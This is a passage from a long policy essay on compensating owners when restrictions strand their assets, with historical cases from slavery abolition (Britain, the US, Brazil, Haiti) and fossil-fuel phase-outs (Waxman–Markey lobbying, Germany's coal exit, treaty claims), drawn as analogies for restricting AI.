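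| Northern United States, 1777–1804 | None | Until age 18–28 for children born later | The children of the enslaved |
| Saint-Domingue (Haiti), 1793–94 | £3.6 million, agreed later | None | The freed nation |

France abolished slavery by decree after the revolution of 1848 and settled the payment a year later, so French planters were paid even though they could not have blocked abolition. Slaveholders in Washington, D.C., also had little power to block it, because most southern members had left Congress by 1862. They received about $300 for each enslaved person, slightly under half the 1860 price, and accepted it readily. *The Economics of Emancipation* (Goldin 1973) suggests that they feared losing everything if the war went badly for them. Owners will settle for less when they expect worse later, though the border states rejected a similar offer from Lincoln.

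#### "Free womb" laws

Several northern American states passed gradual abolition laws that cost taxpayers almost nothing. Pennsylvania's law of 1780 was the model. People who were already enslaved remained so for life. Children born afterward were legally free, but had to work without pay for their mother's owner until they were 28. Brazil, Cuba and most of Spanish America later adopted similar "free womb" laws.

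Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman described the economics in a 1974 article, "Philanthropy at Bargain Prices". Small children cost an owner money because they ate but couldn't yet do much work. Goldin cites their finding that girls began to produce more than they cost to keep at about seven and a half, and boys a year later. The surplus from the following years repaid the owner for raising them, so the children in effect bought their own freedom.

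The owner gave up little. Suppose a law freed a man at 28, when he would have sold for $750. His owner would lose $750, but only 28 years after the man's birth. At a discount rate of 10%, which Goldin uses because it was roughly the return on owning slaves, that loss is equivalent to just $52 on the day he is born. Legislators also had a reason not to free children much earlier, because an owner would save money by abandoning a child whose expected labor was worth less than the upkeep.

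Abolition at this low price took decades. Argentina passed its free womb law in 1813 and ended slavery in 1853, and Venezuela took from 1821 to 1854. Stanley had praised Venezuela to the Commons as a success, with a tax-supported fund that bought people's freedom. He said the number of enslaved people had fallen from 100,000 to 25,000 in about twelve years, but his source was the country's own president, and slavery there lasted another two decades.

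Delay also gave owners time to get around the law. New York passed its law in 1799 and had about 20,300 enslaved people in 1800. By 1820 it had 10,100, although no child born under the law was yet old enough to go free. Allowing for births, Goldin calculates that about 19,000 people are missing from the later figure. Some owners had freed people voluntarily or abandoned children, but one historian of slavery in New York believes that many smuggled people to the South, where they could still sell them. An owner who can move an asset out of a law's reach has little need for compensation. Similarly, an AI company with ten years' notice of a national ban could build its data centers abroad.

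#### Haiti's indemnity

The people enslaved in the French colony of Saint-Domingue won their freedom in a revolt that began in 1791, and declared Haiti independent in 1804. In 1825 France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs for the former colonists in return for recognizing the country. France later reduced the total to 90 million francs, which the table lists as £3.6 million. Haiti borrowed from French banks to make the first payment, and related debts burdened the country into the twentieth century.

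The indemnity Haiti paid France bought recognition and some protection from another French invasion. It freed no one, since slavery in Haiti had ended a generation earlier. The episode shows that former owners can keep pressing a claim long after losing the asset if a powerful government takes their side.

### What £20 million bought

Britain's payment secured the planters' public support for abolition. The condition attached to it also secured the colonial laws that Stanley had requested without success. Emancipation came without a planters' revolt or a collapse of credit in London. But the payment did not preserve plantation output in Jamaica, where freed people could find land of their own and many left the estates. Sugar production there did not return to its earlier level until the 1930s. In Barbados, where there was little spare land, production hardly changed.

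By the time Britain offered compensation, the planters could no longer stop Parliament from voting for abolition, though they could still obstruct its implementation. Stanley even cited how few members they had in the Commons as a reason to treat them generously. The British case suggests that compensation can make a restriction easier to carry out once a government is determined to impose it. It does not suggest that money will win over owners who can still defeat the law.

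### The objection to paying the owners

Many abolitionists thought the payment rewarded a crime. They reasoned that nobody can rightfully own another person, so an owner who has to free someone loses nothing that was rightfully his, and any compensation belongs to the person he enslaved. In July 1833, the Monthly Repository's *On the Ministerial Plan* added that the owners were being compensated twice, with public money and with the labor of the freed through apprenticeship. It argued that receiving either one left them with no claim to the other.

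Stanley argued that Parliament had allowed slavery for generations and courts had enforced contracts for the sale of people, so it would be unfair to make the owners alone pay for a wrong the whole country shared. He declined to discuss whether one person could own another. His argument has some merit, since Britain had taxed slave-grown sugar and its consumers had eaten it, but shared guilt is at least as good a reason for paying the victims. Anthis and Anthis draw a tactical lesson from the campaign, advising reformers to blame society as a whole and to treat owners as people who made a bad investment.

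The more practical reply was that abolition would not have passed without compensation. Beauvois considers compensation one of the driving forces of abolition and points to how often governments granted it. That frequency is weaker evidence than it seems, since governments may have paid because they had to or because legislators were friends with owners and their creditors, as John Smith openly was. France and Washington paid owners who could not block abolition.

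The argument that Parliament had to compensate slaveholders to pass abolition is still fairly convincing for Britain in 1833. The Commons would not even vote for wages during apprenticeship, so a majority for immediate freedom without compensation was very unlikely that year. Whether one would have formed a few years later is harder to say. By 1838 public pressure was strong enough to end apprenticeship early at no further cost to the Treasury, but most owners had been paid by then and had less left to defend. Waiting would also have kept some 800,000 people in slavery, which is why many abolitionists who hated the payment voted for it. The need to win the owners' consent can explain why Parliament paid them, but not why it gave nothing to the people it freed.

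## Where slavery ended without an accepted buyout

In 1861 and 1862, President Lincoln tried to follow Britain's example by offering federal money to slave states that agreed to abolish slavery, but none accepted. American slavery ended through war and a constitutional amendment. In Saint-Domingue it ended through a revolution, and in Brazil through a law that paid the owners nothing.

### Lincoln's offers to the border states

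Delaware, Maryland, Kentucky and Missouri allowed slavery but stayed in the Union when the Civil War began. Lincoln thought the Confederacy would give up sooner if it lost hope of winning them over. He first tried to buy out slavery in Delaware, where the 1860 census had counted only 1,798 enslaved people. In November 1861 he drafted two versions of a bill that would have paid the state $719,200, or $400 per enslaved person. The version he preferred would have spread the payments over 31 years and freed the last people in 1893. Supporters in the state legislature never introduced the bill because they counted votes and found they would lose. Opponents objected to federal interference and warned that abolition would lead to racial equality, so a higher price might not have persuaded them.

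In March 1862 Lincoln asked Congress to promise aid to any state that adopted gradual abolition, and Congress agreed. He calculated that at $400 a person, freeing everyone enslaved in the four states and Washington, D.C., would cost about $173 million, or about as much as 87 days of war. Goldin reports that a House bill would have given a state less, $300 per person in 30-year bonds, once the president was satisfied that the state had freed its slaves. The bill also set aside $20 million to send freed people abroad.

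Lincoln met the border states' members of Congress that July. He warned them that the war would wear slavery away by "mere friction and abrasion" and leave their states with nothing to sell. Twenty of them signed a reply rejecting the plan. They complained, among other things, that Congress had promised money without appropriating any.

Lincoln's warning proved correct. Enslaved people fled to the Union army or enlisted in it, and Maryland and Missouri abolished slavery without compensating owners before the war ended. Delaware and Kentucky kept it until the Thirteenth Amendment took effect in December 1865. Owners in Washington, D.C., had accepted payment in 1862, but Congress could free people there without the owners' consent, while the border states could refuse a buyout and did.

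### The price of a national buyout

Goldin put the market value of everyone enslaved in the United States in 1860 at $2.7 billion. An earlier estimate was about $1 billion higher, partly because it used a sample of sale records with higher prices. Either sum was far too large to pay at once, so Goldin calculated the cost of paying with 30-year bonds at 6% interest. That would take about $195 million a year, or $7.25 for each white American, about 5% of average income. If the government refunded southerners their share of the tax, everyone else would owe $9.66 a year.

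A 5% tax would have been large relative to the tiny federal budget of 1860. Ransom notes that even payments spread over 25 years would have tripled federal spending. Gradual "free womb" emancipation would have cost much less, but under one schedule that Goldin examined, the first people would not have gone free until 1885.

The war cost far more. In *The Economic Cost of the American Civil War* (1975), Goldin and Lewis put the total for government spending, destroyed property and the lost earnings of dead and wounded soldiers at $3.4 billion for the North and $3.3 billion for the South. They then compared what Americans consumed up to 1909 with what they might have consumed without a war, and estimated a loss of $14.7 billion in 1861 values. That figure overstates the war's cost because it includes losses from freed people choosing to work less and from slower growth in demand for cotton.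 A later version that Ransom reproduces removes both effects from the southern figures and totals about $10.4 billion.

The war's direct costs alone were more than twice the price of a buyout. Former owners could also have spent or invested the buyout money, whereas much of what the war consumed was permanently lost. These estimates count a soldier's death only as lost earnings or consumption. Ransom cites newer research that puts deaths at around 750,000.

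The comparison is closer for northerners alone. A $2.7 billion buyout would have cost $115 for each of the Union's 23.4 million people. Goldin and Lewis's main estimate puts the war's cost to the North at $5.2 billion, or about $223 each. Under the assumptions that give the lowest cost, however, the figure falls to $2.3 billion, or $97 each. A northerner who cared only about money could therefore have had doubts about a buyout even knowing in advance what the war would cost.

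### Why the bargain looked worse beforehand

Nobody foresaw how much the war would cost. When the fighting began in April 1861, Lincoln called for 75,000 militiamen to serve for 90 days. Suppose a northern voter in 1859 had put the chance of war at one in five and its cost to the North at $500 million. The expected cost would have been $100 million, so a $2.7 billion payment to avoid the war would have seemed absurd. Lincoln could compare the price of buying slaves' freedom with the cost of 87 days of fighting only after the war had begun, and by then most slave owners were on the Confederate side.

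Owners also had little reason to sell. According to Goldin, the price of enslaved people rose by about 5% a year in the 1850s after adjusting for inflation. Market prices already reflected some expected growth, but an owner who expected more growth than the average buyer did would have wanted more than the market price. Owners could also have held out together, since a government that wanted to end slavery had to buy from all of them. In its declaration of secession, Mississippi valued the property at stake at "four billions of money", almost 50% more than Goldin's figure.

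Most of the money would have come from the North. Southerners would have been partly compensating themselves if they had paid their full share of the tax, and if they had paid nothing, northerners would have sent some $195 million a year to people whom many northerners regarded as criminals or political enemies. Ransom concludes that even those who wanted to end slavery were unwilling to pay for emancipation.

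An Econlib essay questions whether any sum would have worked. It quotes Adam Smith, who wrote that "the pride of man makes him love to domineer", and points to the decades of segregation that white southerners maintained after the war despite the economic cost. The essay also claims that nobody can know what price owners would have accepted, because they never faced the choice. That is true of the Confederate states, but Lincoln did offer the border states a buyout. Delaware refused even though slavery there was already close to extinction and the offer was substantial, which supports the essay's main argument. Owners in Washington, D.C., however, readily took the money once they could no longer keep the people they had enslaved.

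### What emancipation was worth to the people it freed

A buyout at market prices counts only what slavery was worth to the owners. *One Giant Leap* (Hornbeck and Logan 2025) also counts the costs to the people they enslaved. In its model, an enslaver pays r for a year of someone's labor, where r is the person's upkeep plus the yearly cost of owning them. The enslaved person bears a cost c, which includes exhaustion, violence and the loss of control over their own life. Hornbeck and Logan assume that a free worker's wage, w, equals the cost of the work to that worker.

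Landowners in both systems hire until one more worker produces only what that worker costs them. An enslaved person therefore produces r and a free person produces w. Freeing someone changes output by w − r and changes the total cost of labor by w − c. The gain is the change in output minus the change in cost:

(w − r) − (w − c) = c − r

Hornbeck and Logan set r at $60 a year and w at $40, averaged over adults and children. Output then falls by $20 for each person freed, but society still gains if the cost c is more than $60. If enslavers had borne all of c, they would have used far less enslaved labor.

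The hard part is measuring c. One method adds up separate costs. After emancipation, landowners offered freed people about 2.5 times the ordinary wage to keep working in gangs, the intense system used on large plantations, and even that was usually not enough. This puts c at $100 or more. Adding $80 for control over the rest of a person's time raises it to $180.

The other method uses the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from the extra pay people demand for dangerous work. If workers need 150% more pay to accept an additional 1% chance of dying each year, they value their lives at 150 times their annual income. For someone earning $40, that is $6,000, which at 7% interest is equivalent to $420 a year. The table shows the results for four million people.

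| How c is measured | c per year | Gain per person (c − $60) | Total gain per year | Share of 1860 US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pay for gang labor | $100 | $40 | $160 million | 3.8% |
| Gang labor plus control of one's time | $180 | $120 | $480 million | 12% |
| Value of a statistical life | $420 | $360 | $1,440 million | 35% |

Hornbeck and Logan compare these gains to a 4%–35% rise in national productivity, or 7 to 60 years of technological progress at the pace of the time. Measures of output would have shown a loss instead. Farm output in the slave states was about a third lower in 1880 than in 1860, largely because freed people, especially women and children, spent less time in the fields.

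The highest estimate is the most open to question. Wage data show how people trade money against small risks, and Hornbeck and Logan acknowledge that it is difficult to extend this to the certainty of death or enslavement. They also assume that the value people place on their lives rises in proportion to income. Some studies find a faster or slower rise, and the difference matters a lot for people as poor as freed farm workers. Hornbeck and Logan defend the method by pointing to the many people who risked death to escape slavery, and add that it could understate the cost as well as overstate it.

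DeLong (2023), in *What Does Hornbeck & Logan's $1.44 Billion "Aggregate Economic Gain" from Emancipation*, accepts Hornbeck and Logan's case but finds a "certain conceptual vagueness" in the figure. It counts a dollar the same for everyone, although the people who gained were very poor and the owners who lost were rich. Giving more weight to the poor would make emancipation look even better.

The calculation also has the same weakness as Hulten's theorem, since it multiplies the gain from freeing one person by four million. Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, instead model how wages and prices adjust when everyone goes free at once. Their estimate of the welfare gain is near the middle of Hornbeck and Logan's range, but they find GDP rises by 9.1% as freed people move north and into manufacturing and services. Their model lets people move freely,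 whereas freed people actually faced violence, restrictive laws and other barriers, so the 9.1% is better read as an estimate of what emancipation could have achieved.

The lowest estimate, based on gang labor alone, is the safest and still implies that enslaved labor cost more than it produced. Chicago Booth's *Emancipation May Have Generated the Largest Economic Gains in US History* reports that the gains from emancipation substantially exceeded the yearly equivalent of the war's cost. The war's direct costs come to about $465 million a year at 7% interest, so that claim holds for the highest estimate but not for the lowest.

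### Why so large a gain did not pay for itself

According to an idea associated with the economist Ronald Coase, people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will find any deal that leaves them all better off. Emancipation looks like such a deal because, in Hornbeck and Logan's figures, an enslaver took about $30 a year from each enslaved person, while the lowest estimate of that person's gain from freedom is $40.

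Enslaved people had the most to gain from a buyout but could not pay for it. They owned almost nothing, could rarely borrow against future earnings, and often faced laws that made it hard to buy their freedom. Even a willing lender would not have solved the problem, because at 7%, the yearly interest on the average 1860 price of $750 was $52.50, more than the $40 that a free farm worker's labor earned per head. Most of the gain from freedom was rest, safety and family life, which could not be used to repay a loan.

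The government could have borrowed to buy enslaved people's freedom, but it would have had to tax other people to repay the debt. If the 9.1% rise in GDP had happened, it would have been worth about $380 million a year, nearly twice the payments on Goldin's bonds. But much of it would have gone to freed people who were still poor, so workers who were already free would have had to pay. Allen and colleagues estimate that emancipation itself would have left those workers 0.7% worse off.

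The same problem could affect a bargain over AI. Many of the people a pause might protect are not yet born, and AI systems that might benefit from welfare protections own nothing. Neither group can offer investors anything in return, however much it stands to gain.

Bargains of this kind also require both sides to keep their promises for decades. In "Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?" (2003), Daron Acemoglu argues that political bargains tend to fail on this requirement. A court can enforce a contract between two companies, but no outside authority can make a government honor its promises, so whoever holds power later can change the terms.

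Slaveholders who accepted 30-year bonds would have depended for payment on future Congresses that northerners were likely to control. They had some reason for concern, since the Fourteenth Amendment declared all claims for the loss of slaves illegal and void in 1868. Northern taxpayers also had reason for distrust, because southern states could take the money and then restore much of the old system under another name. After the war, several southern states passed "Black Codes" that restricted where freed people could work and punished them for being unemployed.

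Congress did try to make one binding promise when it approved a constitutional amendment in March 1861 that would have permanently barred it from abolishing slavery in the states. Seven states had already seceded, and none came back. Britain had avoided much of this difficulty because Parliament had authority over the colonies and paid owners only after their colony had passed the necessary laws. Lincoln's border-state bill followed the same order, but Congress could not impose abolition on a state that declined.

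### Brazil, 1888

Brazil ended slavery on May 13, 1888, without paying the owners. Earlier laws had freed children born after 1871 and most people over sixty. The number of people officially registered as enslaved fell from about 1.5 million in 1873 to 723,000 in 1887.

Enslaved people brought about the final collapse of slavery in Brazil. From 1886 they left the coffee plantations of São Paulo in growing numbers, often with help from abolitionists and railway workers. That year the courts lost the power to sentence enslaved people to flogging, which made it harder for owners to keep order. In October 1887 army officers asked the regent, Princess Isabel, not to use soldiers to hunt runaways. Owners could still have legal title to people who had fled but no means of bringing them back.

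The planters also stopped acting together. São Paulo was paying for the passage of Italian immigrants, so planters there had another source of labor. Many of them freed their enslaved workers in return for a promise to stay for the harvest. Planters in the older coffee districts of the Paraíba Valley kept opposing abolition. They had exhausted soil, heavy debts and much of their remaining wealth in enslaved people. The Chamber of Deputies passed abolition by 83 votes to 9. Eight of the nine votes against came from Rio de Janeiro province, which included much of the valley.

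Beauvois finds that people at the time regarded payment to owners as a way to reconcile economic, social and political aims. By 1888 Brazil's government could refuse compensation without putting abolition at risk. But many former owners demanded compensation, failed to get it and began supporting the republicans. When army officers overthrew the monarchy in November 1889, few planters defended it. The army had grievances of its own, so abolition was only one cause of the coup. The republic did not pay the owners either, and in 1890 its finance minister ordered officials to burn the treasury's slavery records, probably in part to block claims for compensation.

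### Saint-Domingue

Saint-Domingue was France's richest colony and the world's leading producer of sugar and coffee. When the revolt began in 1791, the colony's roughly half a million enslaved people far outnumbered everyone else. White colonists were already divided over the French Revolution and fighting free people of color, some of whom owned slaves, over political rights.

By 1793 France was also at war with Britain and Spain, and its officials in the colony needed soldiers. One official, Léger-Félicité Sonthonax, declared the enslaved people in the north of the colony free that August, partly to win the rebels to the French side. The revolutionary government in Paris extended abolition to all French colonies in February 1794. It paid the owners nothing, and Haiti's indemnity came later.

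The same French law had abolished slavery in Guadeloupe and Saint-Domingue, but the law alone was not enough to keep people free. In 1802 Napoleon restored slavery in Guadeloupe and sent an army to retake control of Saint-Domingue. The army lost, and in 1804 the colony became independent as Haiti. Only the freed people of Saint-Domingue had an army strong enough to defend abolition.

### The owners' position before the law changed

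In each of these places, slaveholders had split, weakened or been defeated before the decisive law passed. When Congress approved the Thirteenth Amendment, most southern members had left and the Confederacy was close to military defeat. Brazil's planters had lost control of much of their workforce and no longer agreed on what to defend. In Saint-Domingue, the rebels had destroyed many plantations two years before France abolished slavery.

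This pattern partly reflects the choice of cases, which are all places where slavery ended. Owners who kept all their power would presumably have kept slavery too. The timing is still informative, because in none of these cases did owners who could still block abolition agree to it because they were offered a good price.

Economic dependence did not prevent abolition either, although the United States relied heavily on cotton exports and Brazil on coffee. Brazil abolished slavery with much less bloodshed than the United States, partly because its most dynamic planters had found other workers before the law passed. This made abolition cheaper for them and gave them less reason to side with owners who had no substitute. A restriction on AI labor might similarly face a weaker coalition if many of the companies that use it could hire people instead, even if the companies that sell it remained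 opposed.

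## What fossil fuels show about assets that a restriction would make worthless

Governments that want to limit climate change have to make coal mines, oil fields and power stations worth less to their owners. Their attempts provide more recent evidence of how owners respond to a restriction, and share prices and lobbying records show fairly well who expected to lose.

### Carbon lock-in

Economies kept building machines that burn fossil fuels even when cleaner ones were available at little or no extra cost. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, attributes this to technologies developing together with the institutions around them.

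His main example is the car. In 1885 the gasoline engine looked less promising than steam or electric power because it was noisy, complicated and dangerous. It took the lead partly because gasoline was a cheap byproduct of making kerosene. Mass production lowered the price of cars, and each new road or service station made owning one more useful. Universities began to train highway engineers, and cement makers, tire makers and motorists' clubs lobbied the government for more roads. A rival engine then had to compete with this whole system as well as with the gasoline engine. Established firms could also fund investment more easily. Between 1952 and 1995, American companies paid for nearly 90% of their investment out of their own earnings, which they tended to put back into what they already made.

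Unruh thinks lock-in is persistent but not permanent. In a sequel, Unruh (2002) adds that escaping it may take pressure from outside the industry. Seto, Davis and colleagues write in *Carbon Lock-In* that fossil fuels are especially prone to lock-in because the equipment is expensive and lasts a long time.

### How an asset becomes stranded

A stranded asset is one that loses its value before the end of its useful life because rules, prices or technology change. Suppose a company spends €980 million on a coal plant that it expects to earn €100 million a year for 20 years. At a discount rate of 8%, those profits are worth about €982 million on opening day, so the company roughly breaks even. After five years, the government closes the plant without warning, and the company loses the remaining 15 years of profit, then worth €856 million. The plant has repaid only 41% of its cost, measured in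 opening-day money. With ten years' notice, the loss would have been €185 million.

Cheaper technology can strand the same plant without any new law, but this takes longer than one might expect. Suppose the plant's electricity costs €60 per megawatt-hour, with €40 going to fuel and wages and €20 to repaying the cost of construction. If a wind farm can sell power at €50, nobody will build another coal plant. But the existing plant will keep running until wind power sells for less than €40, because the construction money is already spent and the owner gains by running the plant at any price above €40.

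### The size of the losses

Mercure, Pollitt and colleagues (2018), in *Macroeconomic impact of stranded fossil-fuel assets*, estimated the worldwide loss by comparing the fuel demand that investors seemed to expect with the demand that would actually follow. In their worst case, governments surprise investors by limiting warming to 2°C, while low-cost producers in the Middle East keep pumping and push prices down. Fossil fuel assets then lose about $12 trillion by 2035, or $4 trillion in present value at a 10% discount rate. Investors who had already noticed the spread of solar power and electric cars would lose $3 trillion, also in present value. The difference suggests that technology alone would wipe out around $1 trillion of the value that other investors expected.

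These are losses of wealth, and the effect on production is much smaller. Mercure and colleagues found that world GDP would change by less than 1%, because countries that import fuel gain roughly what exporters lose. As with AI shares, owners can lose a lot of wealth while the economy as a whole loses little.

A more recent estimate covers only oil and gas extraction. If investors who had expected 3.5°C of warming came to believe that Europe and East Asia would meet their net-zero targets, the world's oil and gas fields would lose about $1.4 trillion in value. Fields in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, account for 39% of the loss, but investors and governments in those countries would bear 55% of it because they own shares in companies that drill elsewhere. Britain's share of the loss is nine times as large when losses are assigned to the countries where the companies are headquartered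 rather than the countries where the fields are located.

Most of the loss would fall on people who can afford it. The richest tenth of American households would bear about 82% of the loss to American owners, or around 0.4% of these households' wealth. Pension funds around the world would lose about $90 billion directly, and more through the asset managers they use. Compensating every owner would cost most rich countries 1–2% of one year's GDP. However, the industry would lose about four times as much revenue as profit, and much of that revenue pays workers and suppliers.

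The longer an asset lasts, the longer its owners have a reason to resist a restriction that would make it worthless. Mercure and colleagues give lifetimes of 15 to 30 years for an oil well, 50 for a pipeline and more than 50 for a coal mine. The computers in a data center need replacing within several years, so an AI company that stopped buying chips would soon have little hardware left to lose. The buildings and power connections last longer, and the habits of firms that have organized their work around AI may too.

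### Lobbying against the American climate bill

In June 2009 the US House of Representatives passed the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Its supporters in the Senate gave up a year later, a few votes short. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* reports that companies spent more than $700 million lobbying over the bill, about 14% of all recorded lobbying spending in those two years.

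Lobbying records show what a company spent, but not whether it stood to gain or lose from a policy. Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, worked this out from two sets of prices, which avoided relying on what companies said about their own prospects. The first came from a prediction market, where the price of a bet that the United States would pass a climate law showed how likely traders thought it was. The second was the companies' share prices. If a rise of 10 percentage points in the chance of passage makes a company's shares fall by 1%, investors seem to believe that the law would cost the company about 10% of its value.

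The more a company stood to gain or lose from the Waxman–Markey climate bill, the more it spent on lobbying. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* reports that the expected winners, such as General Electric, outspent the expected losers, such as Marathon Oil, Ford and Walmart, while Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, calls the two sums comparable. In either case, the losers' lobbying was more effective per dollar. Meng and Rode fitted a model in which companies compete to influence a policy, and estimated that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. Earlier research had put the climate damage from the bill's failure at $467 billion, so they valued the 13-point drop at about $60 billion.

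The link between share prices and spending is the firmer part of this result. The 13-point estimate depends on the model, because nobody can observe how the bill would have done without lobbying. Other events may also have hurt the bill, since Democrats lost a crucial Senate seat after Ted Kennedy's death and President Obama gave priority to health care. The data also did not show why companies that stood to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively. Gabbatiss reports that the two economists suggested these companies may have been better organized, better informed or more active on related issues. A simpler possibility is that stopping a bill in the Senate is easier than passing one, much as it was for slaveholders.

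In *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy*, Meng estimated that the bill would have reduced the value of listed companies by $150 billion, about a third of the value of the climate damage it would have prevented. The benefits could in principle have covered the owners' losses. But as with emancipation, most of the people who would have gained could not pay the owners, in this case because they live abroad or in the future. The bill would have given some industries free permits to soften opposition, and Meng and Rode calculate that directing more of these to the most likely opponents would have improved its chances of passing.

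### When owners lose value, do they lose power?

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) offers a theory of how this imbalance could change. Some owners hold assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields, while others hold assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal property. In the theory, each group's political power grows with the value of its assets, because the owners can spend more on lobbying and because officials are reluctant to damage an important industry even if nobody lobbies them. A policy that makes oil fields less valuable therefore weakens the people who would fight the next policy. Blocking the policy allows further warming, which weakens the owners of coastal property.

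Companies may also change sides, which Colgan and colleagues call flipping. Some carmakers that had resisted climate rules began to support them once they hoped to profit from electric vehicles. Selling an unwanted coal mine does much less to reduce political opposition, because the buyer then has the same reason to defend it.

The conflict becomes harder to settle when people could completely lose something central to their lives. In Bełchatów, a Polish town of 60,000 people, the mine and power plants directly employ 8,000 and supply a fifth of the country's electricity. Residents venerate the patron saint of miners, and the town's logo is an "on" button. Colgan and colleagues expect people in such a place to defend coal as a way of life as much as a source of income.

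American coal doesn't fit the theory well. Peabody Energy, the country's largest coal company, went bankrupt in 2016 after the industry had lost most of its market value. Yet in 2025 President Trump signed orders to support coal, and his administration made several aging plants stay open past their planned closing dates. Coal has kept its political appeal despite losing much of its economic value, just as former slaveholders kept their seats in southern legislatures. Colgan and colleagues allow for such exceptions, since they treat asset values as a first approximation and expect identity and institutions to matter too.

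The theory treats labor as an asset, which makes it useful for studying AI. A translator whose skills lose value as AI improves is in a similar position to the owner of a house on an eroding coast. The translator loses influence while the owners of AI companies gain it. If the theory is right, a restriction becomes harder to pass as AI spreads, even if more people want it.

### Owners who gain from a restriction

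Climate policy has become easier in one respect because businesses and landowners now earn money from clean energy. The cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023. Manufacturers, developers and landowners with wind turbines now make money when governments restrict fossil fuels. In Texas, the state senate passed three bills in 2025 that would have hindered wind and solar projects, but all three failed in the house after business groups and rural landowners objected.

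The same year showed how limited this protection can be. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 had subsidized clean energy, and its supporters hoped a Republican Congress would not repeal it because most of the resulting investment went to districts with Republican representatives. Eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders in 2024 to preserve some of the tax credits, but in July 2025 nearly all House Republicans voted for a law that ended the wind and solar credits years early. The University of Toronto's *Existential Politics*, a summary of a later book by Jessica Green, also describes the owners of green assets as fewer and politically weaker than the owners of fossil fuels.

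Clean power plants could attract owners because they sell electricity, as coal plants do. AI labor has a less obvious substitute. Staffing agencies and firms that still rely on people would gain from a ban on AI labor, but a pause on training new models would leave them competing with existing AI systems. Few companies other than sellers of monitoring equipment or older models would earn more because of a pause.

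### Germany's coal exit

Germany decided in 2020 to stop burning coal for electricity by 2038. It treated two kinds of coal differently. Owners of plants that burn hard coal, much of it imported, had to compete for payment in auctions. They named the sum they would accept to close, and the government favored the bids that saved the most carbon dioxide per euro. The highest price it would pay fell from €165,000 per megawatt of capacity in 2020 to €89,000 by the last rounds. From 2027 it could close the remaining hard coal plants without paying their owners.

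Owners therefore had a reason to sell early and cheaply, and they did. The first auction removed 4,788 megawatts for €317 million, an average of about €66,000 per megawatt. The winners included Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which had cost about €3 billion and opened only in 2015. Even at the maximum price, its 1,600 megawatts would have brought in about €264 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost. Vattenfall was willing to sell because coal power had become much less profitable. Like the slaveholders of Washington, D.C., the owners accepted a low price when they expected to do worse by waiting.

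Lignite, a soft brown coal that Germany mines itself, has only a few large owners, so the government negotiated with them directly. It agreed to pay €2.6 billion in compensation to RWE in the west and €1.75 billion to LEAG in the east. The European Commission, which polices subsidies in the EU, opened an investigation in 2021 because it doubted that owners should be compensated for profits they might have earned far in the future, when rising carbon prices could make the plants unprofitable anyway. The Commission approved RWE's payment in December 2023. In 2024 it reached an outline agreement with Germany that reserved €1.2 billion of LEAG's payment for fixed costs, such as restoring the land and supporting workers. LEAG would receive the rest only if its plants would have made money had they stayed open.

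In 2022, RWE agreed to leave coal by 2030, eight years early, for no extra payment. In return, the government let it keep two units running longer, because Germany had just lost its Russian gas. RWE was already investing heavily in wind and solar power and expected carbon prices to make lignite unprofitable. This suggests that part of the original €2.6 billion covered years in which RWE would not have wanted to run the plants.

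Parliament promised the largest sum to the coal regions, which are to get up to €40 billion by 2038 for railways, research institutes and other projects. That is over nine times what it promised the lignite owners, and about €2 million for each of the roughly 20,000 people who worked directly in lignite. The aid has not won the regions over politically. The AfD, a far-right party that opposes the coal exit, took more than 40% of the vote in the eastern mining district of Görlitz in 2025. But it did about as well in nearby districts without coal, so the result is weak evidence of whether the aid worked.

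### Claims under the Energy Charter Treaty

Foreign owners can sometimes demand compensation that a government never offered. The Energy Charter Treaty, in force since 1998, lets energy investors from one member country bring claims against another member's government before private arbitrators instead of national courts. The Swedish company Vattenfall used the treaty in 2009 to claim about €1.4 billion from Germany because Hamburg had set strict limits on how its Moorburg coal plant could use river water. The city relaxed the limits in a settlement.

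In 2019, the Netherlands passed a law banning coal power from 2030. RWE and Uniper, two energy companies that had opened large Dutch coal plants only a few years earlier, brought claims under an investment treaty, with RWE seeking €1.4 billion. They also sued in a Dutch court, which rejected their claims in 2022 on the grounds that they could have foreseen such a measure and had a decade to adapt. Uniper dropped its treaty case as a condition of a German government rescue, and RWE dropped its own after Germany's highest civil court ruled that investors could not use the treaty against another EU country. The Dutch government kept its ban without paying either company compensation for it, but only after years of litigation.

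Italy fared worse at first, when arbitrators ordered it in 2022 to pay €190 million plus interest to Rockhopper, a British oil company, for refusing permission to develop an offshore field. Another panel annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators, which left the dispute unresolved. Italy had already left the treaty when it refused permission, but the treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves.

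France, Germany and Poland left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2023, and Britain and the EU itself left in 2025. EU countries have also declared that the treaty does not cover disputes among them, but this does not stop investors from outside the EU. In 2023 the Swiss utility AET, which owns part of a German hard-coal plant, brought a claim against Germany's coal phase-out. Other investment treaties give foreign owners similar rights, so a country that restricted AI might face claims from the foreign owners of its data centers. The threat would be greatest for small countries, since one lost case could cost them a noticeable part of their budget.

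### Spain's agreement with its miners

Spain directed its money mainly at workers. In October 2018 its Socialist government agreed with mining unions and employers to close most of the remaining coal mines by the end of the year. It promised about €250 million over the following decade for early retirement, severance pay, retraining, land restoration and new businesses. Many miners could retire at 48. The closures eliminated more than a thousand jobs.

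Diane Bolet, Fergus Green and Mikel González-Eguino studied how the agreement affected the next general elections, in 2019. They used difference-in-differences, as in the research on Italy's ChatGPT ban, and found that the Socialists gained ground in coal-mining municipalities relative to similar ones without mines. Interviews suggested that this was partly because the unions had negotiated the agreement and could vouch for it locally.

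This is good evidence that a government can close an industry without losing the votes of the people who work in it, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. EU rules already required unprofitable mines to close by the end of 2018 or repay their subsidies, so many miners were probably comparing the agreement with closure on worse terms. The industry had also shrunk so much that the government could treat the remaining miners generously at little cost.

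### Paying owners or paying workers

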